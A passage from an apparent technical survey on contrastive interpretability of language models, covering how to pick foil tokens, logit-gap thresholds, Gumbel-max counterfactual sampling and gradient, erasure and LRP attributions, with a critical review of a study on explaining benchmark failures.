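The foil, once substituted, must lead back to a correct answer, and this requirement removes most cases. In their appendix, Tan and colleagues state it more loosely, asking for a token that would "plausibly" lead to a more correct continuation. The strict version excludes foils that only look better. For example, a comma-free word after "halls" is of little use if the model adds a comma three words later anyway.

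However, the test result depends on both whether the token is right and whether the model can finish the answer from there. A small model may continue from the correct digit in a calculation and then make a new mistake two lines later. The correct digit then fails the test, even though the original error was real and the contrast would have been informative.

A success rate over several continuations is more reliable than a verdict on a single one. *Phi-4 Technical Report* uses such a rate to search for pivotal tokens. If the model reaches the right answer in 5% of endings after the target and 60% after the foil, the pair is clearly useful, even if the foil's most likely ending is one of the failures.

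A token's rank is a poor substitute for the test. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their answers with each of their 20 most likely first tokens. Accuracy hardly changed from the first rank to the twentieth, although the tokens' probability fell steeply. The largest gap in accuracy was 6.3 percentage points, for Qwen3.6-27B, between two tokens whose probabilities differed by about five orders of magnitude. First tokens are a special case because a model can open a good answer in many ways, while a digit in the middle of a calculation leaves less freedom. But the result means that a researcher has to test each candidate. Choosing the highest-ranked token that passes makes the foil more natural, but it doesn't make its recovery more complete.

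Tan and colleagues also tested how much the choice of foil matters. For each of 12 randomly chosen failures, they built three more pairs with the same target and other plausible foils. They compared the ten prompt tokens that contributed most to the model's preference for the target. On average, 7.51 of the ten matched those found with the original foil. They concluded that the recovery requirement could be relaxed.

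This is weaker support than it seems, because it comes from only twelve cases and the comparison covers only tokens that favour the target. All the pairs share the same target, so much of the evidence for it will be the same whichever foil is used. Changing the foil should mostly change the evidence for the foil, which this overlap doesn't measure. Even so, about a quarter of the leading tokens changed, which fits the earlier example in which the important word depended on whether the foil was "Sydney" or "Paris".

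A pair also depends on the model's settings when it wrote the answer. Tan and colleagues switched off thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, for every benchmark except GAIA2. When they switched it on for 21 IFEval cases, the target and foil changed in four, and in another the text never ended.

### What the logit threshold excludes

Tan and colleagues required the target's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, for two reasons. First, running the same model at lower numerical precision can change logits by up to about 0.5, so a smaller gap might disappear or reverse on another machine. Second, a difference of 1 makes the target about 2.7 times as likely as the foil, which they regard as a meaningful preference.

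If only two tokens share all the probability, a difference of 1 corresponds to 0.73 against 0.27, so the threshold excludes anything closer to an even split. Searches for uncertain choices rank those near ties highest, because entropy is 0.69 for an even split and falls to 0.58 at the threshold. A researcher who searches by entropy and then applies the threshold would therefore discard the highest-ranked positions.

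In the Australian example, "Canberra" exceeds "Sydney" by 0.83 and "Paris" by 7.35, so the threshold would reject "Sydney", the model's own main alternative, and accept "Paris", which a researcher had to supply. In the Phi-4 report, "product" at 0.66 and "negative" at 0.31 differ by log(0.66/0.31), or 0.76, which is too small to pass. From the same report, "(b)" at 0.88 and "(a)" at 0.12 differ by 1.99 and would pass.

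In Tan and colleagues' data, the threshold removed no cases from GAIA2 or EvalPlus and few from IFEval. On MATH it removed 13.3% of all failures, or about a quarter of those that had a foil.

A fixed threshold may also be stricter for some kinds of token than for others. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits received higher certainty scores than word-like tokens in all five models studied. Two digits could therefore pass the threshold more easily than two words whose difference in meaning is just as important. A researcher who mixes these types should at least report the differences separately for each type.

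A threshold on the gap makes sense for explaining a firm preference, because a gap of 0.1 may only reflect rounding. For continuation pairs, what matters is how much the endings differ, and a near tie is an advantage because the model would often write either one.

### How likely the alternative has to be

The threshold sets a minimum distance between the two tokens but no maximum. Taking the foil from the top ten doesn't set a maximum either, because a confident model may give its tenth choice a probability of one in a million. In one of Tan and colleagues' IFEval cases, the model wrote "First" where it should have opened a pair of angle brackets, and the logit difference was 5.25. "First" was therefore about 190 times as likely as the foil, so the foil's probability was at most about 0.5%, well below the 5% floor that Bigelow and colleagues used.

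*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares keeping a fixed number of candidate tokens with keeping only those above a probability floor. DiffusionGemma is a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing from left to right. In the later steps, it usually gives almost all the probability to one token, and the other seven in its top eight are largely arbitrary. A floor of 3% removed most of these. Ordinary models have the same problem wherever one token has almost all the probability.

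A researcher can combine a floor on the foil's probability with Tan and colleagues' threshold on the logit difference. With a floor of 5% and a threshold of 1, the foil's probability must be between 5% and about 27%, and the logit difference between 1 and about 2.9. In the remaining pairs, the model has a clear preference but would still sometimes write the foil. Using both limits also leaves fewer positions to choose from.

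The researcher then either takes the most likely alternative or draws one at random. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) set the original token's probability to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and sampled from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. In the Australian example, "Sydney" would have 0.27/0.38, or 71%, of the probability that remains after removing "Canberra". Always taking the most likely alternative gives the same foil every time, which suits explaining a single answer. Random draws represent the model's alternatives better over hundreds of pairs, but some pairs will be odd.

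### Synonyms and shared first tokens

Many likely alternatives say the same thing in other words. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to sort them, originally developed to detect false statements. The method replaces the original word with each alternative and compares the two versions, up to that word, using a separate entailment model, which classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If the version with the alternative implies the original version, the alternative counts as another wording of the same claim. If it contradicts the original, the alternative counts as a different claim of the same type. If it does neither, the alternative counts as the start of a different type of claim.

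Suppose a biography says that someone studied "painting", with a probability of 0.4. "Art" has 0.2, "sculpture" 0.2 and "in", which might introduce a place or a year, 0.1. "Sculpture" is the natural foil, because "art" hardly changes the meaning and "in" changes the subject. From the same labels, Fadeeva and colleagues calculate how much of the relevant probability supports the original meaning:

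CCP = P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradiction))

Here the value is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The calculation excludes "In". A position with high entropy and a value near 1 probably offers only a choice of wording, so a researcher could skip it rather than resample endings there.

The accuracy of the labels depends on how the candidates are compared. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a version that compares tokens without the surrounding sentence, so it can easily misjudge words whose meaning depends on context. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) replaces the entailment model with a faster rule that counts candidates as contradictory if similar tokens appear next to them on Wikipedia. Synonyms also tend to have similar neighbours, but in a check of 100 synonym pairs and 100 pairs of words that were only related, the synonyms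 scored as clearly more compatible.

Connecting words are harder. Fadeeva and colleagues assign a value of 1 to every function word on a standard list, including "but" and "so". That is reasonable for checking facts, but it would discard a choice between "so" and "but" that reverses a conclusion. Treating every connective as important would be no better. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measured how the probabilities of tokens in a model's reasoning changed when the model received different information about the answer. The largest changes, both up and down, were mostly at words such as "But", "So" and "Wait", which a model can easily exchange for one another. A change in a connective's probability is therefore weak evidence that the word affects the answer, and only comparing the endings can show whether it does.

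Another problem is that one token can begin many words. *Conceptizer* (2026) gives the example of the token "safety", which also begins "safetylines". A token's logit combines the evidence for every word that starts with it. Fadeeva and colleagues avoid this by letting the model complete each alternative to a whole word before comparing meanings.

If both alternatives begin with the same token, they can't be contrasted at that position. "New York" and "New Zealand" share "New", so the comparison has to move to the next position, between "York" and "Zealand". A researcher can then explain why the model gave one a higher probability than the other after "New", but not why it wrote "New". To compare the full names, a researcher can add up the log probabilities of each name's tokens, but the result no longer comes from a single activation.

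### One token or a whole continuation

The Phi-4 Technical Report argues for pairs that differ in a single token. According to the report, once two texts have diverged substantially, comparing the probabilities of their individual tokens is not very informative, because each token follows a different text. Using the report's full example solution as the preferred text in training would also push the model strongly towards "(a)", the token that nearly ruined that solution.

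A single token can be hard to interpret. In one of their programming examples, the model has just written an opening bracket inside a condition. The good token is "other" and the bad one is "num", both ordinary variable names. The difference is clear only from the continuations, where "other % 3" tests whether a number is divisible by three and "num * 2" starts a different calculation. A researcher can use the token pair for measurement and keep a few continuations of each token to see what the choice was about.

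When the continuations themselves are being studied, they should match in length and style as well as prefix. If one has 40 tokens and the other 90, averages over their activations also reflect length. The simplest fix is to cut both after the same number of tokens. Another is to sample several continuations for each side and choose the most similar pair, but this selects texts by what happens later in them and may remove part of the effect. Having the same model write both continuations avoids a difference in authorship, which would return if a stronger model or a person wrote one of them.

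Continuations of equal length can still have tokens that don't correspond. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses hand-designed sentence pairs and requires that each answer add exactly one token to its sentence, that the two answers be different tokens, and that every word begin at the same token position in both sentences. The model must also answer both versions correctly. Of 320 templated pairs, 252 passed the final selection. Model-derived continuations rarely line up this well, so position-by-position comparisons are safest close to where the two continuations diverge.

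### Keeping the random draws the same

Two endings can differ even if changing the token had no effect, because the model samples each one at random. A researcher who resamples after the foil therefore sees the combined effect of the new token and the new random draws. Chatzi and colleagues remove the effect of the new draws by using the same draws for both texts.

They rely on a method called the Gumbel-max trick. At each position, the program adds a random number U(w) to the logit z(w) of every token w and writes the token with the highest total:

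next token = the w with the largest z(w) + U(w)

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution. A program can generate one as −log(−log r), where r is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When one of these numbers is added to each token's score and the token with the highest total is chosen, each token is chosen with its softmax probability, so the result is ordinary sampled text. Because the random numbers don't depend on the model's scores, the researcher can reuse them for the second text. The researcher replaces the target with the foil and lets the model continue with the same random numbers at every later position.

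In one of Chatzi and colleagues' illustrations, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue and continues, "It is the color of the sea." Suppose that after "blue" the next sentence could start with "It" (logit 2.0) or "Thanks" (1.8), and that the random numbers added to these logits are −0.3 and −1.0. The totals are 1.7 and 0.8, so the model writes "It". Changing "blue" to "purple" shifts the logits slightly, to 1.9 and 2.0. With the same random numbers, the totals are 1.6 and 1.0, and the model still writes "It". With newly drawn random numbers, it would write "Thanks" about 52% of the time. In the illustration, reusing the random numbers after the change to "purple" gives "It is the color of lavender", while ordinary resampling gives "Thanks for asking."

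Chatzi and colleagues then compared the two methods on 2,000 questions from real users, with Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They replaced one random token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. Keeping the random numbers the same produced new endings that needed fewer edits to match the originals, for both models and across different sampling settings.

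The two continuations can start out the same and later diverge. In one story, changing a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve left the text the same for a while, but the ending went from lonely to happy. Since the random numbers were fixed, the new name must have changed the model's probabilities enough to alter a word, which then changed what followed.

Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every step. After the substitution, the model starts from a longer input than in the original run, so a program that reused only the random seed would apply the first random numbers to the wrong position.

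If nobody recorded the random numbers, a researcher can reconstruct plausible ones. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this at each position as follows:

1. Draw a total for the token that actually appeared, from a Gumbel distribution centred on log S, where S is the sum of exp(z) over the vocabulary.
2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution centred on its own logit, allowing only values below the first total.
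3. Subtract each token's logit from its total to get its random number.

If nothing changes, the model is then certain to produce the original text again. Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to change the model instead of a token. They edited GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, and regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Rome appeared in 54.6% of the new versions, and unrelated details changed too. In one sentence, Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in 1308, and in the new version Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108. They call the original and the new text a minimal pair, but only the change to the model is minimal, and the texts can differ in many places.

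Shared random numbers can also make estimates more precise. Suppose two tokens each lead to some answer half the time. With 30 separate endings for each, the standard error of the gap is about 0.13. If each ending after one token shares its random numbers with an ending after the other, and the outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the standard error is

√(2 × 0.25 × (1 − ρ) / 30)

A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 0.09. However, each pair of endings needs a new set of random numbers. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), reusing the random numbers behind an observed token always makes that token more likely in the second text. Many reconstructions from a single answer would therefore bias the estimated outcomes towards that answer.

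The method has other limits. It assigns random numbers to positions, so if one text contains an extra word, the words after it no longer get the same numbers. Other sampling procedures produce the same probabilities as one based on the Gumbel distribution but different second texts, so there is no single correct answer to what the model would have written. When a model always writes its most likely token, as in Tan and colleagues' study, there are no random draws to hold fixed.

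Researchers can also relax the control on purpose. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a paper on rewriting students' essays, describes reconstructed random numbers as a way to adjust how closely a new text follows a reference text.

### A general procedure

1. Record the model, prompt and sampling settings, and fix the exact position and target.
2. List the other tokens above a probability floor, for example 5%, and complete partial words.
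3. Remove alternatives that only reword the target or change the subject, but keep connecting words.
4. Put each remaining token in the target's place, sample endings from the same model and compare the outcomes with those after the target.
5. Choose the likeliest alternative whose outcomes differ in the way that matters for the question. If none does, record the case as a failure, or label a foil from another model or a person as such.
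6. Check the logit difference. To explain a firm preference, require a minimum such as 1. To compare outcomes, accept near ties.
7. For continuation pairs, generate both endings with the same random numbers and cut them to the same length.
8. Repeat the analysis with at least one other foil, and report how many cases each step removed.

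## Explaining why the model preferred one token to another

The logit difference between a target and a foil gives the researcher a single number to explain. Attribution methods divide this number among the words of the prompt, or among the model's layers and activations, with positive shares favouring the target and negative shares favouring the foil.

### A difference between two vectors

For every token a in its vocabulary, the model stores an output vector u(a). To get the token's logit, it multiplies u(a) by the final activation h, number by number, and adds up the products (written h · u(a)). For target t and foil f, this gives

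z(t) − z(f) = h · u(t) − h · u(f) = h · (u(t) − u(f))

Suppose h is (2, 1, 3), u(t) is (1, 0, 2) and u(f) is (0, 1, 2). The logits for t and f are then 8 and 7. Subtracting u(f) from u(t) gives (1, −1, 0), and the dot product of this with h is 2 − 1 = 1. The third number in h adds 6 to both logits, so an explanation of the difference between them can ignore it.

The final activation is the initial vector plus what each layer added, so multiplying each addition by u(t) − u(f) gives that layer's share of the logit difference, as long as the researcher treats the rescaling just before the output step as fixed. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, also split each attention layer's share among the positions it read from. In the middle layers, attention has already mixed information from earlier words into the vector at each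 position, so they estimate the mixture and use it to divide each position's share among the words. In their illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". If the word "upon" makes up half of the vector that added 10 and a quarter of the vector that added 4, it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 to the logit.

### Dividing the difference among the words

Gradient times input treats the model as one large function of the prompt. Each word enters the model as a vector x(i). The gradient lists how fast the logit difference changes when each number in that vector increases slightly. Multiplying each rate by the number itself and adding up the results gives the word's share:

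share of word i = x(i) · gradient of (z(t) − z(f))

If a model computed the difference as 3a − 2b, with a = 2 and b = 1, the shares would be 6 and −2, which add up to the actual difference of 4. Language models are not linear like this. Suppose a component's output rises with its input up to 1 and then stays constant, and one word has pushed the input to 2. A slight change to the word doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the word's share are both zero, even though the word raised the output. The method is fast because one forward and one backward pass give every word's share. A simpler variant, the gradient norm, adds up the absolute values of the gradient. It shows which words the difference is sensitive to, but not whether they raise or lower it.

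Erasure removes a word, for instance by setting its vector to zero, and measures the change:

share of word i = (z(t) − z(f)) with the word − (z(t) − z(f)) without it

Erasure works for the component that has reached its ceiling, because the component's output falls from 1 to 0 without the word. It fails when either of two words would be enough on its own, because removing just one changes nothing and erasure then assigns no importance to either. It also requires one run on the full prompt and another for each token, or 201 runs for a prompt of 200 tokens.

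Yin and Neubig introduced the contrastive versions of these measures for language models in 2022. Their main example is GPT-2's choice of "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from". Without a foil, gradient times input usually gives the largest share to the word just before the prediction, here "from". Invented numbers for erasure show why a foil changes this:

| Erased word | Effect on "barking" | Effect on "crying" | Effect on "walking" | "Barking" minus "crying" | "Barking" minus "walking" |
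|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| "dog" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| "from" | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

"From" matters most when each verb is explained separately, because it calls for a word ending in "-ing". All three verbs end in "-ing", so the effect of "from" nearly disappears when the preferred verb is compared with either alternative. "Dog" then accounts for the preference over "crying", and "stop" for the preference over "walking", as in Yin and Neubig's results.

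Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit difference at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each component divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a component adds 8 from one input and −2 from another to get 6, and receives a relevance of 3, it passes back 4 and −1. A component with only one input passes everything back, even if its output has reached its maximum and its gradient is zero. A word's relevance is the total that arrives at its input vector.

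A program can do this by changing how it computes gradients inside the non-linear components and then multiplying the resulting gradients by the activations. One backward pass then gives a relevance for every activation at every layer. Tan and colleagues use a version for transformers called AttnLRP, which does not force the shares to add up exactly to the logit difference.

### Grammar tests and human readers

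Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive explanations find the right words by using sentences in which grammar determines the answer. They took 12 of BLiMP's 67 sets and used the unacceptable word as the foil. After "Many teenagers were helping", for example, the target is "themselves", the foil is "herself", and the deciding word is "teenagers". They ranked the words of each sentence by their share and recorded the deciding word's rank. The score is the average of one divided by that rank, so it is 1 if the deciding word always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

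| Method | GPT-2, no foil | GPT-2, with foil | GPT-Neo, no foil | GPT-Neo, with foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Adding the foil improved every method's average score on both models, but random rankings already scored 0.58 and 0.59 because the sentences are short. The foil's effect also varied widely between sets of sentences. In sentences like "Phillip was lifting this mouse", with "mice" as the foil, the deciding word is "this", which comes just before the answer. Gradient times input scored 0.98 on this set without a foil and 0.51 with one. When an adjective separated the two words, as in "this upset child", the foil raised the score from 0.35 to 0.45. The method probably scored 0.98 without a foil because it tended to mark the preceding word, whatever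 that word was.

The foil improved all three methods on all three of Yin and Neubig's measures when GPT-2 preferred the acceptable word, but the results were mixed when it preferred the unacceptable one. Researchers often want to explain such errors, but the test is less suitable for these cases. If GPT-2 wrote "herself" because it ignored "teenagers", an accurate explanation should not rank "teenagers" first.

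The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of foil. Ferrando and colleagues compared "has" with "have" in a sentence whose subject was "report". Gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure gave different results, and none of them picked out "report", but the method that traces each layer's additions did. That method also matched the known evidence better than the gradient and erasure methods on nine of the BLiMP sets and two other collections.

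Yin and Neubig also tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, for a total of 4,000 judgements. The pairs came from the twenty easily confused pairs mentioned earlier. A pair's confusion score is the lower of the scores for the two directions, so a pair scores high only if each word is a plausible substitute for the other. "Wine" and "grape" scored highest of the ten pairs chosen by this score, at 0.0106, while "summer" and "winter" scored only 0.0003.

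| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input, no foil | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, with foil | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, no foil | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Including the foil raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, a gain at the edge of statistical significance (Yin and Neubig, p = 0.050). It had a much larger effect on how often the students called an erasure explanation useful. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, even with contrastive explanations.

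### Foils that need the same evidence

A target has thousands of possible foils, but many should lead to similar explanations. Yin and Neubig tested this by grouping foils by their explanations. They took the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as targets and the 10,000 most frequent vocabulary items as foils. For each target, they chose 500 sentences from Wikipedia articles and computed the explanation against every foil in every sentence. They then joined each foil's 500 explanations into one list of numbers and clustered the foils with similar lists.

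When the target was "he", one group contained only feminine words ("she", "her", "herself" and "hers"), whereas the words closest to "she" in GPT-2's input vectors include "he", "they" and "we". When the target was "page", one group contained plural nouns such as "tabs" and "icons", and when the target was "man", one group contained nouns for inanimate things. The target "black" had one group of colours and another of words such as "Asian", "Italian" and "British", which matches the two senses of "black".

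These groups can guide the choice of foils. Two foils from the same group will probably give the same explanation, so a second colour adds little to a comparison of "black" with "white", while a nationality would test something else. But each group reflects explanations from 500 sentences taken together, including ones where the foil was very unlikely. In a single sentence, the model's likely alternatives may all belong to one group. The clustering also covers only gradient-based explanations, because erasure would have taken too much computation.

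### The forbidden comma

Tan and colleagues applied contrastive attribution to the pairs they had selected from benchmark failures. In the Shakespearean itinerary for Japan, which was supposed to contain no commas, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after "thy golden halls" instead of the foil "and". On a heatmap of the prompt, words that favour the comma are red and words that favour "and" are blue.

The ban on commas should have a strongly negative share, shown in blue. The word "commas" had no negative share in Qwen3-0.6B but a clearly negative one in the larger Qwen3-4B. Tan and colleagues call the smaller model's pattern "underweight relevant tokens". They call another pattern "overweight irrelevant tokens", as in the programming problem where Qwen3-0.6B wrote "(a" instead of "(min". An earlier "(a" in the prompt pushed the model strongly towards the error, and its influence was much smaller in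 Qwen3-8B.

The paper's comparison of attribution methods describes the comma case differently, listing "not allowed" and "commas" among the words to which AttnLRP gives higher importance. The two descriptions are consistent if "commas" had a large positive share, so that mentioning commas made a comma more likely. In that case, the small model would have responded to the word in the wrong direction rather than neglected it, and repeating the ban in the prompt might make things worse.

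In this case, plain gradients instead highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that gradients are less accurate. This is weak evidence, since an explanation of an error need not highlight the words that should have prevented it. In a more informative test, they took 60 randomly chosen failures and masked the highest-ranked words one after another until the error was no longer the model's most likely token.

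| Method | Words masked on average | Failures in which the error disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, another version of LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The words that LRP ranks highest therefore influence the choice. But the test counts any change of the top token as a success, even if the new token is also wrong. The comparison doesn't include masking words in random order, so it is unclear how many masks that would take. Tan and colleagues suggest that people could use the rankings to revise prompts. That seems most promising when a misleading word caused the error. If the model gave too little weight to an instruction, masking the words that favour the error does not make the instruction more effective.

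### How many failures the method explained

Tan and colleagues first looked for an explanation in the heatmap. If they found none, they built an attribution graph, which shows how relevance passes between activations in successive layers. A program finds the connections into an activation by starting from that activation's relevance and passing it back to an earlier layer. Tracing each position separately would take too long, so the program puts copies of the same text in a batch and traces a different activation in each. With 252 tokens, 16 copies reduced the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds but used about 16 times as much memory. The program then keeps only the strongest connections, up to 85% of the total relevance between two layers, and discards everything that does not lead to the final prediction.

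The graph helped to analyze a case in which Qwen3-0.6B wrote "First" when it should have opened a pair of angle brackets. The model had just repeated the request, as instructed in the prompt. The heatmap showed strong evidence for both tokens. In the graph, the evidence for each grew at a similar rate until layer 16, where the evidence for the brackets jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook the evidence for "First". Further contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 put "First" ahead again. In the prompt, "First" is the next word after the passage to be repeated, so the model was probably still copying. The graph shows at which layers "First" regained the lead, but not why the tendency to copy was stronger.

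The heatmap alone was enough to explain most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, even though GAIA2 prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens. On MATH, many failures remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues examined the graph. In one, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and continued with "0", although the next digit is 1. A heatmap can show that the digits of the problem mattered, but not which step of the calculation went wrong. Each node in the graph sums the relevance of a whole activation, so the graph doesn't show the calculation inside it. Tan and colleagues expect that explaining such cases will require tracing individual numbers within the activations.

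In another MATH case, the graph attributed the error mainly to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a bias built into the model that overrode the reasoning. But attention heads often attend heavily to this token regardless of the text. The heatmaps leave this token out for that reason, so they can omit a large part of the logit difference.

The exact success rate is hard to establish because the published counts conflict. The percentages of usable cases imply about 196 across the four benchmarks, or 145 without GAIA2. A statistical appendix, however, gives 57 as the total for those three benchmarks. The heatmap explained 34 of the 57, or 60%. The annotation figures give a rough idea of the differences between benchmarks. In the first round, two people classified each case as explained by the heatmap, by the graph or by neither, and then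 labelled the pattern in the explained ones:

| Benchmark | Cases classified | Agreement on how it was explained | Cases with a pattern to label | Agreement on the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 21 | 71.4% | 18 | 38.9% |
| EvalPlus | 19 | 47.4% | 12 | 58.3% |
| MATH | 16 | 50.0% | 5 | 40.0% |

Underweighted words were the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. On IFEval, Tan and colleagues assigned 70% of 20 cases to underweighting alone, 5% to overweighting alone and 25% to both. Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree about 56% of the time, more often than the annotators did in the first round. After discussing the definitions, the annotators agreed on 83.3% of the patterns in 24 EvalPlus cases. Tan and colleagues give no second-round figures for the other benchmarks. The discussion may have clarified the categories, or the annotators may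 only have learned to resolve doubtful cases the same way.

Underweighting is hard to judge by eye. An annotator can see that a misleading word has a large share, but has to decide how large a neglected instruction's share should have been. An annotator who knows that the answer broke a rule will look for that rule in the heatmap and may conclude that its colour is too pale.

Sorting the failures automatically did not help. Tan and colleagues grouped the 23 cases the heatmap did not explain by how relevance built up across the layers, and separately by where the relevance came from. The two groupings had almost nothing in common, and one group in the first grouping contained only three cases.

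### Larger models and later checkpoints

Comparing two models on the same pair avoids some of this guesswork, because the larger model provides a standard for how much an instruction could count. Tan and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B. In most cases the larger models preferred the foil. The instructions' average share was not negative in the smallest model, but was clearly negative in both larger ones. When a larger model corrected the error, the task description and the answer so far also favoured the foil, but when it did not, the shares were almost the same in all three models.

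The evidence is too weak to establish the paper's conclusion that larger models improve in the intended way and do not merely exploit superficial cues. The shares that AttnLRP assigns to the text add up approximately to the logit difference, so when that difference becomes negative, their total must fall too. The lower total in the corrected cases is therefore largely a result of arithmetic. The comparison does show that the change occurred in all three parts of the text, not only in the instructions.

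The selection of cases also favours the larger models. All the pairs come from errors of the 0.6B model, so even another model of the same quality, but with different weaknesses, would probably do better on them. For the larger models, the pairs are also no longer model-derived, because these models continue a text that the small model wrote and might never have written "thy golden halls" themselves.

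Tan and colleagues collected IFEval failures from Olmo-3-7B-Think after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and followed the same pairs through twelve later checkpoints. The preference for the wrong token declined steadily. The shares shifted most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mainly those of the task description and the answer so far, while the share of the instructions fell more gradually. Training on pairs of better and worse answers moved all three parts further towards the foil, and the final stage of reinforcement learning changed little.

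Selection alone would tend to produce a large shift immediately after step 1,000, because some of the errors at that checkpoint will have been close decisions that almost any further training could reverse. To separate this effect from learning, a researcher could also collect failures at a later checkpoint and trace them back through earlier checkpoints.

### What changes with the foil

Suppose that c(i, t) is the share of word i in the target's logit. With gradient times input or erasure, its share in the comparison with foil f is c(i, t) − c(i, f). Replacing f with another foil g changes that share by

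(c(i, t) − c(i, g)) − (c(i, t) − c(i, f)) = c(i, f) − c(i, g)

The target no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the change is the explanation for why the model preferred f to g. In the table for "barking", the share of "dog" falls from 2.5 to 0.1 when "walking" replaces "crying", so "dog" supports "walking" by 2.4 more than it supports "crying". If two foils depend on the same evidence, as the colours do for "black", swapping one for the other hardly changes the explanation.

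Testing several foils therefore takes little compute, because a researcher can calculate the shares for each likely token separately and subtract them in any combination. Five candidates need five backward runs and give ten token pairs. The rule also applies to LRP in its modified-gradient form, but not to the gradient norm, because the difference between two absolute values is not generally the absolute value of the difference.

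When Tan and colleagues changed the foil in 12 cases, about a quarter of the ten words that most favoured the target changed. The rule suggests testing the foil's effect more directly, by reporting each word's share of the difference between the foils. If a word's share is large, its part in the explanation depends on the choice of foil.

A researcher who does not want to choose can explain the target's log probability. Its gradient is

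gradient of log p(t) = Σ p(w) × gradient of (z(t) − z(w))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This follows from log p(t) = z(t) − log S, because the gradient of log S is the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. Explaining the log probability is therefore the same as averaging the explanations against every foil, each weighted by how likely the model was to write it. In the Australian example, "Sydney" would count 675 times as much as "Paris". The average already removes what all the likely words have in common, but it mixes the different questions that separate foils would answer.

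### Keeping the rival fixed

The foil can also change during an experiment. Researchers often alter part of a model and measure how the gap between an answer and its strongest rival responds, and the alteration may bring a different rival to the top. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, avoid this by choosing the rival before they intervene. They take the correct answer a to a multiple-choice question and the highest-scoring other token b in the unaltered model, and measure

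change = (z(a) − z(b)) after − (z(a) − z(b)) before

Suppose that a, b and a third token c have logits of 5.0, 4.0 and 3.9, and that an intervention changes them to 5.0, 3.0 and 4.2. The gap between a and b grows from 1.0 to 2.0, a change of +1.0. The gap between a and its highest-scoring alternative shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8, a change of −0.2. Both figures are correct, but the second combines the effect of the intervention with a switch of foil from b to c. Comparing only a and b would not show whether c had overtaken a, so it makes sense to check the other likely tokens as well.

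The first token here is the correct answer, whether or not the model chose it. When the model is wrong, the rival is usually the token the model preferred, so the sign is the reverse of the sign in Tan and colleagues' measure. The rival still comes from the model's own scores.

Keeping the rival token fixed is especially important in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and selects only a few of them for each token. Replacing one expert can alter which experts the later layers select, which makes the logits jump. If the rival token also changed, it would add abrupt changes in the slope of the measured gap that would be hard to separate from the effects of the experts.

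The jumps cause problems for any attribution based on gradients, since a gradient describes only small, smooth changes. Xu and colleagues used gradients and second derivatives at five points to predict the effect of replacing experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The average error was 0.055 logits, about half the average size of the effect. When they prevented later layers from selecting different experts, the error fell to 0.0002, even though the effects were still 91% as large. Using twenty points instead of five hardly helped. Estimating the later selections separately reduced the error, but this currently takes more computation than making each replacement and running the model.

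## Comparing and patching activations between two runs

Attribution traces a preference within a single run. Running the model on both sides of a pair gives a second set of activations, computed from a slightly different input. A researcher can copy these into the first run, one at a time, and see which ones change the answer.

### Copying one activation

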